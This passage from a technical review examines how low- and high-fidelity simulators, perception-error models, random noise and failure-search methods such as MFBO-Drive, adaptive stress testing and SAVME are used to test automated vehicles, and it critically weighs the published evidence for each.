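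The model also raised collision agreement from 70.3 to 85.2 percent on 500 recordings of staged, dangerous situations at a test track, none of which it had trained on. All these comparisons use real sensor data, which makes them stronger evidence than most in this field. However, they cover only planned paths over three seconds, so they don't show whether a car would behave the same way over a whole drive, when each error can affect the next decision.

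### The right number of misses in the wrong places

Random noise might have done badly in that study because its magnitude was wrong. Zhu and Feng (2025) controlled for this in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*. Their model, MIDAR, predicts which vehicles a lidar detector will miss, using the vehicles' positions and sizes and an estimate of how many laser rays reach each one. They compared it with random dropout, which deletes vehicles at the detector's actual miss rate for each distance.

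The test reconstructed the paths of all vehicles on a stretch of motorway in CARLA from the detections of 40 automated cars. The average position error was 1.525 with the actual detector, 1.522 with MIDAR, 1.372 with random dropout and 1.306 with perfect detection. Random dropout, which matches the miss rate, therefore closed only about 30 percent of the gap between perfect and actual detection. Vehicles deleted at random soon reappear, while those behind a lorry stay hidden as long as it blocks the view.

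In a second application, traffic lights used the cars' detections to adjust their timing. The average delay was 58 seconds with perfect detection, 64 with random dropout and 77 with MIDAR. No run used the actual detector, so we can't tell whether 77 seconds is accurate.

MIDAR needed about 0.5 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 21, and each simulation step took a little over a third as long. It leaves out phantom objects because they are rarer than misses, so it can't show a car braking hard for an object that isn't there. In the real nuScenes recordings, phantom objects were not much rarer, at 2.65 per frame against 3.30 misses.

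### A noise model for a small racing car

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) compared simulated and real crash rates for the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by lidar. Earlier researchers had proved four controllers safe in simulation, but the controllers crashed on a real track. Shiny surfaces reflected the laser away, so the walls appeared to have gaps in the lidar data. When the researchers covered those surfaces, the car crashed much less often.

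Waite and colleagues trained networks of five sizes to predict which rays would be lost at each position, then set the predicted rays to the maximum range. They had only 115 real trajectories and trained on all of them, which left no separate test set. The table gives the percentage of safe runs for three of the networks, each labelled by the share of training scans it reproduced with no wrong rays.

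| Controller | Real car | 61% of scans correct | 87% of scans correct | 100% of scans correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 88 | 88 | 97 |
| 2 | 90 | 75 | 92 | 74 |
| 3 | 90 | 85 | 98 | 91 |
| 4 | 0 | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Average gap from the real car | – | 14 points | 12 points | 15 points |

All the networks correctly showed the fourth controller to be by far the worst, which the original simulation had not done. But the network that reproduced every training scan perfectly gave crash rates furthest from the real ones. With so little data, it may have memorised the recordings, and only tests on new recordings could show whether it had.

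Waite and colleagues argue that the simulated runs are a kind of test because the car strays from the recorded positions. This is partly true, but the crash rates they compare against come from the same collection of real data. The steering commands were close on average but sometimes differed by the full 30-degree range. The team also proved that one controller, with an added noise filter, takes a corner safely from a range of starting positions. The proof covers only the modelled noise, so its value depends on how accurate the noise model is.

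### What nuPlan's noise test can show

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) added perception errors to nuPlan, the simulator that *Sim2Val* later used. The objects in nuPlan's recordings were detected by software that uses data from before and after each moment, so they are more accurate than what a car could detect while driving. To imitate a car's own perception, the paper added uniform random noise to each object's size, position and heading, with the variance taken from the difference between these detections and those made in real time.

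| Planner | Score with original objects | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver, trained on original objects | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| UrbanDriver, trained on noisy objects | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. Noise of this size lowered the ordinary planner's score by 0.03. Training on noisy objects reduced the drop to 0.01, but the resulting planner scored lower than the ordinary one both with and without noise.

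Nobody ran the planner with the car's actual detections for comparison, so the table can't show that the noisy simulation is closer to reality. The noise as described also doesn't remove or invent objects, and the data exclude night and heavy rain, when perception is likely to be worse. The small drop in score is therefore weak evidence that perception errors don't matter much.

### Where learned errors go wrong

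Errors that depend on the scene are the main difficulty. In the parked van example, suppose that the perception system misjudges only vans with polished sides, which make up 16 percent of vans, and that the car hits every one of them. Adding the same random error to all vans would give the correct failure rate but spread the failures evenly over all vans, so it would reproduce any particular real failure only 16 percent of the time.

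A model can include polished sides only if someone has recorded them. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that detection depends strongly on distance and other conditions, and observed similar behaviour on a real road when a person partly hid a stop sign. The paper takes this as confirmation of its simulations, but two road cases are limited evidence.

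Matching the average error is also not enough, because most errors have no consequences. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gave the planner PDM-Closed the output of real detectors in 1,440 recorded moments. Detection affected the collision measure in only 24 of them, so a noise model could be accurate in the other 1,416 and still be wrong about safety.

The errors also belong to one version of one perception system. After an update, the old model describes mistakes that the car may no longer make and omits any new ones. If the sensors haven't changed, developers can run the new software on old recordings and train the error model again, without new driving. A different vehicle is harder, since its sensors see the world from other positions. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), adapting detectors to such changes let PDM-Closed succeed more often with all three detectors tested,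 mainly because it had fewer collisions. An error model fitted before the adaptation would have missed that improvement. (Even with true positions, the planner succeeded in only 89.7 percent of cases, so perception was not its only weakness.)

Rare errors are the hardest to deal with, because a model can't learn errors that are missing from its training data. If a dangerous error occurs in one scenario out of 10,000, a training set of 2,500 scenarios has a 78 percent chance of containing no example, and a set of 125 has a 99 percent chance. Testers can add such errors by hand, as *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does with missed objects, phantom objects, delays and gradual drift. This can show that a planner would fail if an object vanished for two seconds, but testers still need real data to find out how often objects vanish like this.

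## Random perturbation and data sets of mixed fidelity

Testers can also perturb a low-fidelity simulator by shifting objects by random amounts, blacking out part of the camera image, or changing a physical parameter such as the car's mass. This requires no recordings from real sensors, so it takes far less work than fitting an error model to a perception system. They hope that many perturbed low-fidelity runs, pooled with a few high-fidelity ones, will predict high-fidelity results better than the same number of unperturbed runs would.

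To check this, a researcher would have to fit one model with the perturbation and one without it, then compare their predictions on held-out high-fidelity results. Such published comparisons are hard to find. The closest is the Uber study by Wong and colleagues, in which random noise lowered collision agreement on held-out recordings, but the researchers did not pool the noisy results with real ones. Support for random noise therefore comes mostly from statistical reasoning and experiments on related questions.

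### Noise added to a score

Let F be the real result of a scenario, G the simulated result, and E a random error that averages zero and is independent of both. Adding E to the simulated result leaves its covariance with the real one unchanged:

Cov(F, G + E) = Cov(F, G)

But it raises the variance of the simulated result from Var(G) to Var(G) + Var(E). Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it falls from ρ to

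ρ′ = ρ / √(1 + Var(E)/Var(G))

If the correlation is 0.9 and the noise has half the variance of the simulated results, the new correlation is 0.9/√1.5, or about 0.73. A control variate can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation, so the limit drops from 81 to 54 percent. With unlimited simulated runs, each real drive would be worth about 5.3 drives without the noise and 2.2 with it. By the same formula, noise of this relative size would have reduced the equivalent number of real drives in the intersection test from *Sim2Val* from about 870 to about 314.

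The estimate would still be right on average, because the best value of β shrinks to allow for the noise. Noise that averages zero can't correct a systematic error. If a simulator overstates every distance by two metres, the distances will still be two metres too long on average after the noise is added.

### Matching the spread of real results

Real results vary for reasons that a simple simulator leaves out, such as low sun or a late detection. Adding random noise to the simulated results can give them the same spread, which makes them look more realistic as a group but makes them less accurate individually.

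For example, suppose that simulated safety scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a scenario fails if it scores more than 2 below the average. The real score is the simulated score plus independent variation with a variance of 0.5. The real failure rate is then 5.1 percent, but the simulated rate is only 2.3 percent. Adding independent noise of the same variance to the simulated scores corrects the failure rate exactly, but lowers their correlation with the real scores from 0.82 to 0.67.

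The table shows what this means for 10,000 scenarios, of which about 510 fail in reality. Counts are rounded to the nearest five.

| Simulated scores | Scenarios flagged as failures | Real failures among them | Spurious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, threshold of 2 below average | 230 | 155 | 75 |
| With noise, threshold of 2 below average | 510 | 185 | 325 |
| No noise, threshold of 1.63 below average | 510 | 265 | 245 |

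The noise uncovers about 30 more real failures but also adds about 250 false alarms. A tester willing to check 510 scenarios would do much better to keep the scores without noise and relax the threshold.

Even the corrected failure rate depends on knowing the right noise variance. If the tester had guessed 1 instead of 0.5, the simulated failure rate would have been 7.9 percent. The tester needs real results to find the right variance, and could use those same results to correct the estimate directly.

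### Where noise could help

These calculations add noise to a finished score. If the noise is instead in the scenario or the driving system's inputs, the car reacts to it, and the average result can change.

Suppose a car always stops in time for a pedestrian who steps out at least 20 metres ahead, and always hits one who steps out any closer. The outcome changes abruptly at 20 metres, and a Gaussian process fits abrupt changes badly. The tester then runs each scenario many times, shifting the pedestrian by a random distance with a standard deviation of one metre. The share of runs that end in a collision is 84 percent at 19 metres, 50 percent at 20, 16 percent at 21 and 2 percent at 22. These percentages form a smooth curve that a Gaussian process can fit. If real pedestrians vary by the same amount, the percentages are also real failure probabilities, which a single unperturbed run can't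 provide.

This requires many runs. After 100 runs at 21 metres, the estimate of 16 percent has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the noise is only added to the score, repeating the run only recovers accuracy lost to the noise. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the average of ten noisy runs has a correlation of 0.88 with the real result, slightly worse than one clean run.

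A tester who averages distances rather than pass/fail verdicts can also miss a failure. In the emergency-braking example used to explain co-Kriging, the low-fidelity simulator gave a minimum distance of 0.5 metres for a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb at 4 seconds and 2.0 metres at 5 seconds. If it also gives 2.0 metres at 3 seconds, the average over the three times is 1.5 metres, which counts as a pass. Averaging the verdicts instead gives a failure rate of one in three.

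Random changes may also widen coverage, since they lead the car into situations that nobody planned. But in Wong and colleagues' study, simple random noise added between four and five false alarms for each extra collision it found. Random noise could still be worthwhile in a search for failures if scenarios can be rerun quickly in the high-fidelity simulator.

Noise may also stop a surrogate model from learning a simulator's artefacts. If a simulator updates ten times a second, a pedestrian who steps out just after an update goes undetected for up to a tenth of a second, in which a car at 10 metres per second travels a metre. The results would then vary with the pedestrian's start time in a pattern that repeats every tenth of a second. A flexible model could learn this pattern, although a simulator with a different time step would not produce it. Shifting each pedestrian's start by a random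 amount of up to a tenth of a second blurs the pattern but barely affects the broader relation between timing and danger. For this to work, the noise has to be large compared with the artefact and small compared with the effect the tester wants to measure.

Noise of this kind might have helped the Tallinn shuttle, whose settings worked only when it detected other vehicles as perfect boxes. Random changes to the size of those boxes could have kept the tuning algorithm from relying on perfect detection, but they would not have reproduced cases where a vehicle disappears from the lidar data altogether.

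### Altered vehicle parameters

Changing a physical parameter the same way in every run, for example by making the car lighter, causes an error that follows a pattern. A two-level model can learn that pattern from a few high-fidelity runs, but it can only average out an error that changes at random from run to run.

In the simulated part of *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, the Volkswagen team made fixed changes to the vehicle model. The unaltered model stood in for the real car, and each altered copy served as a low-fidelity simulator. One copy was 300 kilograms lighter, another had its front axle 10 centimetres closer to the centre of gravity, and a third had tyres that were 3 percent too strong. The team ran 80 simulations on each copy, 40 to explore the full range of controller settings and then 40 to home in on good ones.

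Small changes to the car moved the best settings a long way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best value of one setting rose from 0.03 to 0.34 with the stronger tyres, and another rose from 0.42 to 1.00 with the lighter car. The researchers attribute this to the planned path, which takes the car close to the limit of its grip, where a slight error in the model has a large effect on steering. Each optimum comes from a single search, so some of the movement may be between settings that perform almost equally well. Despite these shifts, the two-level method came within about 0.01 of the best possible score in its first ten high-fidelity runs and learned faster than a model without low-fidelity data.

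This shows that a two-level model can tolerate a moderately inaccurate simulator, but not that adding errors on purpose is useful. The largest tyre error the team tried slowed learning the most.

The team drove the real Golf only with settings from the unaltered vehicle model, so there is no real-vehicle result for the perturbation itself. The track scores measure how well a controller follows a path, but a tester who wants to predict failures needs a model that is accurate for bad settings as well as good ones.

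### Mixing real and simulated images

Pooling all the data and ignoring their source is the simplest way to combine fidelities, but it is a mistake when estimating an average. In the earlier control-variate example, 100 real drives averaged 10.0 metres from the nearest vehicle and 900 further simulated drives averaged 12.5. Pooling them gives 12.25 metres, while the control variate gives about 10.5. A data set that is 90 percent simulated takes on 90 percent of the simulator's average error, and adding random noise to the data does not change this.

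Mixing does less harm when the aim is to train an object detector, because a neural network can learn what a car looks like in both kinds of image. In *Multi-Fidelity Training*, Seif describes research at Purdue University that replaced a significant part of a detector's real training images with simulated ones, which reduced accuracy by about 4 percent. The article doesn't specify the share of images replaced, the data set, the test images, or whether the loss is in percentage points, and it doesn't mention added noise.

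The article also doesn't name an underlying paper. The most likely sources are Seif's master's thesis and a conference paper, both titled *A Multi-Fidelity Approach to Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2024). An Acquisition Innovation Research Center report on research for the US Department of Defense, *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), includes both in its publication list.

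Seif argues that simulated images are so much cheaper that the savings can pay for other ways of recovering the lost accuracy. That is plausible, but the article gives no price for either kind of image.

The 4 percent figure describes how well a detector works after training on a mixture of images, and the developer still has to test that detector on real ones. The figure doesn't measure how well a simulated test of a finished vehicle predicts the result of a real test. It also doesn't measure how much the loss matters for safety, since most missed objects don't lead to a crash.

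Other research on mixed training data has similar limits. *Simulated RGB and LiDAR Image based Training of Object Detection Models* (2023) reports a substantial gain from training a detector first on CARLA images and then on a smaller portion of the real images in KITTI. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Tasks* (2025), some earlier studies compared detectors trained on real images with those trained on synthetic images but never tried a mixture.

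The Purdue group has also used perturbation, but for other purposes. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, blurred a video in two ways to create lower-fidelity versions for a system that detects and tracks people. Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, tested a detector on simulated video of a car driving through a roundabout. One requirement was that the detector work with 25 percent of its view hidden at random. They added this occlusion to the finished video as one of several conditions in a method for planning tests.

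Neither study measured whether the perturbed video predicted real performance better than the clean one. A figure such as 25 percent is also too vague to show how hard the test is. Scattered specks that change with every frame might cover a quarter of the image without hiding a pedestrian, while one fixed patch of the same area could hide the pedestrian throughout the vehicle's approach.

### Translating simulated images

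A tester can also make simulated images look more like real ones, rather than changing them at random. An image translator is a neural network that gives a simulated image the look of a different set of images while keeping the road and objects in place. Amini and Nejati (2024) compared three translators in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*. Image translation differs from the learned perception errors of ContextNoise because the driving system still has to process an image.

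Their own translator, SAEVAE, consists of two networks. They train the first to compress and rebuild real images. It rebuilds other images less accurately, so its error measures how much an image differs from the real set. They then freeze it and train the second network to alter simulated images so that the first can rebuild them accurately, while keeping their content. The method doesn't need matching pairs of real and simulated images. The alternatives were CycleGAN, which trains competing networks to convert images in both directions, and neural style transfer, which repeatedly adjusts an image until its textures resemble those of a chosen example.

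Amini and Nejati tested four networks that steer a car from camera images, and one object detector. They trained the steering networks on the Udacity Jungle data set, which stands in for real images but is not real-world data, and tested them on images from BeamNG. They trained the detector on KITTI and tested it on a synthetic counterpart. They also let the steering networks drive on 100 random roads in BeamNG and counted a lane departure whenever at least half the car left its lane. The last column is the average of their figures for the four networks.

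| Test images | Steering error (lower is better) | Car detection score (higher is better) | Lane departures per road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training images | 0.245 | 0.0143 | – |
| Simulated, unchanged | 0.522 | 0.0065 | 2.1 |
| Simulated, SAEVAE | 0.364 | 0.0079 | 1.4 |
| Simulated, CycleGAN | 0.469 | 0.0038 | 1.7 |
| Simulated, style transfer | 0.522 | 0.0054 | 2.1 |

SAEVAE closed 57 percent of the gap in steering error, while style transfer, which Amini and Nejati describe as an image perturbation method, closed none of it. Some of the gap may come from a difference between drivers, which image translation can't remove. A human driver supplied the correct steering angles for the Udacity set, and BeamNG's own controller supplied them for the simulated set.

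The detection results are much weaker evidence. Two of the three translators made detection worse, and the scores are so low on the usual 0-to-1 scale that the detector found hardly any cars correctly, even in real images.

In the driving tests, SAEVAE reduced lane departures by 24 to 40 percent, depending on the network, although the reduction was not statistically significant for one of the four networks. The "up to 80%" in the paper's introduction appears to come from a different measure, the car's average distance from the edge of its lane. SAEVAE took 0.05 seconds per image and slowed the simulation by 8 percent, while style transfer took 4.69 seconds per image.

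A lower count of lane departures is not necessarily more realistic, because a translator can reduce the count by hiding genuine failures as well as by removing spurious ones. Only matching drives on the target platform could tell these apart. Amini and Nejati checked that the translated images remained varied and still exercised the networks about as thoroughly as before, but those checks can't show whether a particular failure would also happen on a road.

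For three of the four steering networks, the translators also raised the correlation between driving tests in the simulator and offline tests, in which a network predicts steering angles for a fixed set of images. This could save money, because offline tests take a fraction of the time and developers can use them to predict some of the driving results. But both kinds of test used simulated images, so the higher correlation does not show how well either predicts a real drive.

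### Separating the effect of noise from that of extra data

If a study adds 1,000 noisy low-fidelity runs to 50 high-fidelity ones and its predictions improve, this does not show that noise helps, because the improvement could come entirely from the extra runs. Sorokin and colleagues faced a similar question about a method that learns which of two simulators to use for each scenario. They replaced the learned choice with a random one and found that the gains came from the learned choice and not just from having two simulators.

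The same approach would work for noise. A researcher could fit the same surrogate model to five data sets:

| Data set | High-fidelity runs | Low-fidelity runs |
|---|---|---|
| High fidelity only | 50 | none |
| Clean | 50 | 1,000 scenarios, run once without noise |
| Noisy | 50 | the same 1,000 scenarios, run once with noise |
| Noisy repeats | 50 | the same 1,000 scenarios, run ten times with noise |
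| Large and clean | 50 | 10,000 different scenarios, run once without noise |

The difference between "clean" and "high fidelity only" is the benefit of the low-fidelity data. The difference between "noisy" and "clean" is the effect of the noise, since nothing else changes. "Noisy repeats" and "large and clean" take the same computing time, so comparing them shows whether ten noisy versions of a scenario are more useful than ten new scenarios. A further set with noise fitted to a real sensor would show whether the type of noise matters.

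The researcher would have to choose the noise level using separate high-fidelity runs, and include those runs in the total compute. Trying ten noise levels on the final test set and reporting the best would make noise look useful even if it had no effect. The comparison should also count missed and spurious failures separately, because random noise tends to reduce missed failures by adding many spurious ones.

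Such an experiment needs enough failures to be informative. If two models' predictions differ on 20 of the held-out failures, one model has to predict at least 15 of them correctly before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A test set with 100 failures would probably contain enough of these differences, and at a failure rate of 5 percent, collecting those failures would take 2,000 high-fidelity runs. At the run times Sorokin and colleagues measured for emergency braking, those runs would take about 17 hours and the 20,000 low-fidelity runs about 89 hours. The total is less than a quarter of the 480 hours their own experiments took.

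## Searching for failures across simulators of different fidelity

At a failure rate of 5 percent, a tester who picks scenarios at random has to run about 20 to find each failure. A search is faster because it uses earlier results to choose the next scenario. With several simulators, or one with adjustable settings, it can also choose how realistic each run should be. Most runs can then be low-fidelity and take little compute, but a search that relies too heavily on them will waste time on spurious failures.

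### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation looks for the highest or lowest value of something that takes a long time to measure. It fits a surrogate model to the results so far, and the model gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every scenario not yet run. An acquisition function combines these two numbers into a single score. The search runs the scenario with the best score, refits the model and repeats.

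Suppose a tester wants to find the scenario in which a car comes closest to a pedestrian. The model predicts a distance of 1.2 metres for scenario A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 2.0 metres for scenario B, with a standard deviation of 1.5. One common acquisition function subtracts the standard deviation from the prediction, and the search runs the scenario with the lowest result. That gives 1.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the search runs B first, even though A looks more dangerous. If B is harmless, its standard deviation drops to almost zero and A comes next. The search therefore divides its runs between scenarios that look dangerous and scenarios whose predictions are uncertain.

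### MFBO-Drive

Osikowicz and colleagues extended this method to several fidelities. Their version, MFBO-Drive, searches for the scenario with the lowest driving score in the MetaDrive simulator. They varied the fidelity by running MetaDrive at 10, 20, 30 or 60 updates a second, which took one, two, three or six units of computing time respectively. Each scenario is a road made of five pieces, such as a curve or a roundabout, with up to 40 other vehicles, and takes 461 numbers to describe. The driving system under test is a small neural network that comes with MetaDrive.

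The researchers compared six kinds of surrogate model on 4,000 results from running 1,000 scenarios at each of the four frame rates. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, scored 0.83. The best linear model scored 0.40, and a Gaussian process scored −20.7.

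The Gaussian process's score of −20.7 is weak evidence of how well a properly fitted one could do, because the researchers left every model at the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, which keep a Gaussian process's length scale fixed. The forest's score of 0.83 may be too high. If the researchers split the 4,000 results at random, as their description suggests, the forest's training data almost always included the tested scenario at another frame rate, usually with nearly the same score. In a real search, the forest has to predict results for scenarios that aren't in its training data, at first from about 20 results.

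In each round, MFBO-Drive fits a forest of 100 trees to all the results so far. It uses the average of the trees' outputs as its prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. It picks a scenario as in the example above, always using the predictions for 60 updates a second. To choose the frame rate, it checks 10, 20 and 30 updates a second in turn, and runs the scenario at the first rate whose predicted score differs from the predicted score at 60 by less than a set threshold. If none does, it runs the scenario at 60.

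In a preliminary study, the standard method relied too heavily on low-fidelity runs in the early rounds, when the model had few high-fidelity results to check them against, and it settled on misleading scenarios. MFBO-Drive therefore skips the comparison at random in a tenth of the rounds and runs the scenario at high fidelity, with 60 updates a second.

To have a known answer to test the search against, the researchers ran 100,000 random scenarios at the highest frame rate and recorded the lowest score. Each search picked scenarios from this collection with a budget of 600 units, enough for 100 runs at 60 updates a second. The researchers repeated every search 50 times and compared MFBO-Drive with random testing and ordinary Bayesian optimisation, both of which used only the highest frame rate.

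### What the 16.8 percent measures

Simple regret is the gap between the most dangerous scenario a search has found so far and the most dangerous of all 100,000, with both scored at 60 updates a second. When this gap is plotted against the budget used, the area under the curve is 16.8 percent smaller for MFBO-Drive than for ordinary Bayesian optimisation, and 36.7 percent smaller than for random testing. This is the "improvement in cost-effectiveness" that the paper reports. It is not a saving in computing time, and it does not count failures, since the search returns a single scenario.

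Nearly all of the advantage over ordinary Bayesian optimisation came early:

| Budget spent | Chance that MFBO-Drive had the smaller gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 68% | 0.002 |
| 200 units | 60% | 0.09 |
| 300 units | 53% | 0.57 |
| 600 units | 48% | 0.67 |

By the end, the two searches did equally well. MFBO-Drive would help a tester limited to 17 high-fidelity runs, but it would not improve the final result for one who can do 100.

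Part of MFBO-Drive's early lead comes from fitting more runs into the initial random phase, which has little to do with its model. Each search uses its first 60 units on random scenarios. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses six units per run, so it completes ten runs in this phase. MFBO-Drive picks the frame rate at random and uses three units per run on average, so it completes about 20.

The forced high-fidelity runs did not improve the average result either. Without them, the area under the curve was about 8 percent smaller still, but some searches became unstable. Forcing half of all runs to use the highest frame rate made the area 22 percent larger. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the final gap, so the forced runs are best seen as a safeguard against an occasional bad search.

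MetaDrive is also an easy case for this approach, because the low- and high-fidelity simulations differed only in frame rate, which barely affected most scores. Osikowicz and colleagues leave heavier simulators and more advanced driving systems to future work.

### Adaptive stress testing

MFBO-Drive fixes the whole scenario before a run starts, whereas adaptive stress testing controls the car's surroundings during the run. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. At every time step, the program sets, for example, a pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's sensor readings.

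The reward makes the program look for likely failures. The reward for each step is the logarithm of the probability of the program's action, which is a negative number, and a run that ends without a failure gets a huge penalty. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence that ends in a crash has the highest total. Suppose one crash takes ten moves with a probability of 0.5 each. Its total is 10 × ln 0.5, or −6.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.001. Another crash takes nine moves with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.0001. Its total is −10.2, so the first crash, which is about 25 times as likely, gets a higher reward.

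This learning takes tens of thousands of simulation steps, which is a problem if each step is slow. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) proposed finding a failure in a simple simulator, then adapting it to a realistic one.

### The backward algorithm

A failure found in the low-fidelity simulator usually doesn't carry over exactly to the high-fidelity one. If the pedestrian makes the same moves there, the car may brake a moment earlier and miss. The backward algorithm treats the low-fidelity failure as a demonstration to improve on. It replays the same moves in the high-fidelity simulator until ten steps before the end, when the car is already close to the pedestrian, and trains a program to choose the remaining moves. Once the program has found a crash from there, the starting point moves back four steps and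 training continues. Because the program has already learned to cause a crash from the later point, it only has to learn a short stretch at each stage. Random variation in its moves lets it depart from the demonstration where the two simulators differ.

The same procedure filters out spurious failures. The program makes a limited number of attempts from each starting point. If it finds no crash, it moves back to an earlier point, because the last few steps of the demonstration may be misleading. If it moves back five times in a row without finding a crash, it rejects the failure as spurious. Rejection often takes little computation because the first attempts are only a few steps long.

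Koren and colleagues tried this on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car used a standard car-following formula, which they modified to treat a pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead. The table shows how many steps each search took to find a crash.

| What the low-fidelity simulator simplified | Low-fidelity steps | High-fidelity steps without a demonstration | High-fidelity steps with the backward algorithm | The same, reusing the low-fidelity network |
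|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter to smooth noisy sensor readings | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No lidar simulation | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

The last column shows the results when training started with the neural network from the low-fidelity search instead of an untrained one. Reusing the network was faster whenever it worked, but Koren and colleagues saw cases where the reused network never found a failure and an untrained one did. They suggest that the reused network had already settled on a narrow range of moves and no longer explored enough.

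The largest reduction in high-fidelity steps, 95 percent, came where the simulators differed most. In that test, the high-fidelity simulator modeled a lidar with 30 beams and built a map of occupied space from its readings. The algorithm could add an error to the distance measured by every beam that hit an object. The low-fidelity simulator had no beams, so the researchers replayed its failure with the lidar errors set to zero, and the algorithm had to learn useful errors by itself. Without that failure as a demonstration, the algorithm had to learn the pedestrian's moves and the lidar errors together, which took 135,000 steps.

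The test without a filter is unusual because the low-fidelity simulator was in a sense the noisier of the two. The car reacted directly to raw measurements of the pedestrian, and the failures found this way still cut the number of high-fidelity steps by 58 percent. There was no noise-free version for comparison, so this result doesn't show that noise in the low-fidelity simulator is useful. The program also chose the measurement errors to cause a crash, rather than drawing them at random.

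Counting only high-fidelity steps overstates the method's savings if low-fidelity steps aren't much faster. In the test without a filter, 112,000 low-fidelity steps saved 26,200 high-fidelity ones, so total computing time falls only if a high-fidelity step takes more than 4.3 times as long as a low-fidelity one. Turning off a filter is unlikely to make that much difference. The condition is easy to meet when the high-fidelity simulator is slow. In DriveSim, NVIDIA's realistic driving simulator, the backward algorithm took ten hours to find a crash in 4,060 steps, or about nine seconds a step. At that speed, a search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days. The researchers did not run such a search in DriveSim for comparison.

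The paper gives one figure for each search without showing how much it varies across repeats, so the exact percentages may be partly due to chance. Every test ended in success, so the results don't show how much time the rejection rule saves or how often it rejects a low-fidelity failure that has a realistic counterpart.

### Learning which simulator settings matter

The searches described so far use a few fixed levels of fidelity, but a modern simulator may have dozens of settings, and it is rarely obvious which affect safety. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) varied 16 settings of a commercial simulator from Applied Intuition. The settings included the number of updates per second, shadows, the lens model, how far the camera sees, how many times a lidar ray can bounce, and random noise in the camera and lidar. Thirteen of them have a short list of possible values, which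 alone gives 128,000 combinations.

SAVME learns about each simulator setting separately, so it doesn't have to test every combination. Every training round runs one scenario twice, once at full fidelity and once with a trial set of faster, lower-fidelity settings. The trial succeeds if both runs produce the same pass-or-fail result and the second takes less than a chosen fraction of the first's time. SAVME counts the successes and failures for every value of every setting, such as shadows on and shadows off. It then chooses the next trial by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each value at random, based on its counts, and selects the value with the highest draw for each setting. Draws vary more for values with few trials, so SAVME still selects those values occasionally. It also uses Thompson sampling to learn which scenario parameters tend to cause failures, in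 this case counting a failure in the full-fidelity run as a success.

The driving system detected vehicles and people with a camera and a lidar, followed a fixed path, and braked if it predicted a close approach. The researchers trained on eight types of scenario taken from crash reports involving automated vehicles, for 500 rounds, and then made 100 test runs. They did this three times, with different limits on the low-fidelity run's share of the time.

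| Time limit for the cheaper run | Test runs that failed in both simulators | Actual share of full-fidelity time | Failures found in a given time, compared with random full-fidelity testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 26% | 9 times as many |
| 30% | 74% | 25% | 18 times as many |
| 20% | 29% | 22% | 8 times as many |

For comparison, 17 percent of random scenarios failed at full fidelity. The 18-fold gain is therefore the product of runs that were four times as fast and a failure rate 4.4 times as high, which SAVME achieved by learning where failures lie. The higher failure rate doesn't require a low-fidelity simulator, since a search at full fidelity could learn the same thing. The 18-fold gain is also the best of three results, each from a single training run with different settings. All three took almost the same time to run, so most of the difference between 8-fold and 18-fold comes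 from the number of failures found.

The 18-fold figure also excludes the time needed to confirm the failures. At the best settings, 100 low-fidelity runs take as long as 25 high-fidelity runs and reveal 74 real failures. Confirming those takes another 74 high-fidelity runs, plus one for every spurious failure, for a total equivalent to at least 99. Running all 100 scenarios at high fidelity would take practically the same time, with no chance of missing a failure. Starting at low fidelity saves time when most scenarios pass. If only 17 in 100 failed, running all 100 at low fidelity and confirming the failures would take as long as 42 high-fidelity runs.

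Training takes longer than ordinary testing because every scenario runs twice. SAVME had still found more failures than random testing after 50 to 80 minutes, before training ended, because it was already concentrating on dangerous scenarios. In two new types of scenario, a search that started from the learned settings found 50 to 100 percent more failures than one that learned them from scratch.

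All three sets of learned settings lowered the simulation from ten updates a second to two and turned off shadows, but they had little else in common. If run time is proportional to the number of updates, the lower update rate alone would cut it to about a fifth, so the other 15 settings may have contributed little to the speedup. SAVME turned off camera noise in two of the three sets and lidar noise in only one, which suggests that simulated noise had no clear effect on the verdict. With the tightest time limit, it also made the lidar ignore everything closer than 13.6 metres, which is surprising because the car has to stop for pedestrians. Schlichting and colleagues acknowledge that treating the settings as independent may be too simple. For example, a short lidar range might be dangerous only when the camera image is bad, and separate tallies for each setting can't capture that interaction.

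### Cheaper simulators with sensor noise

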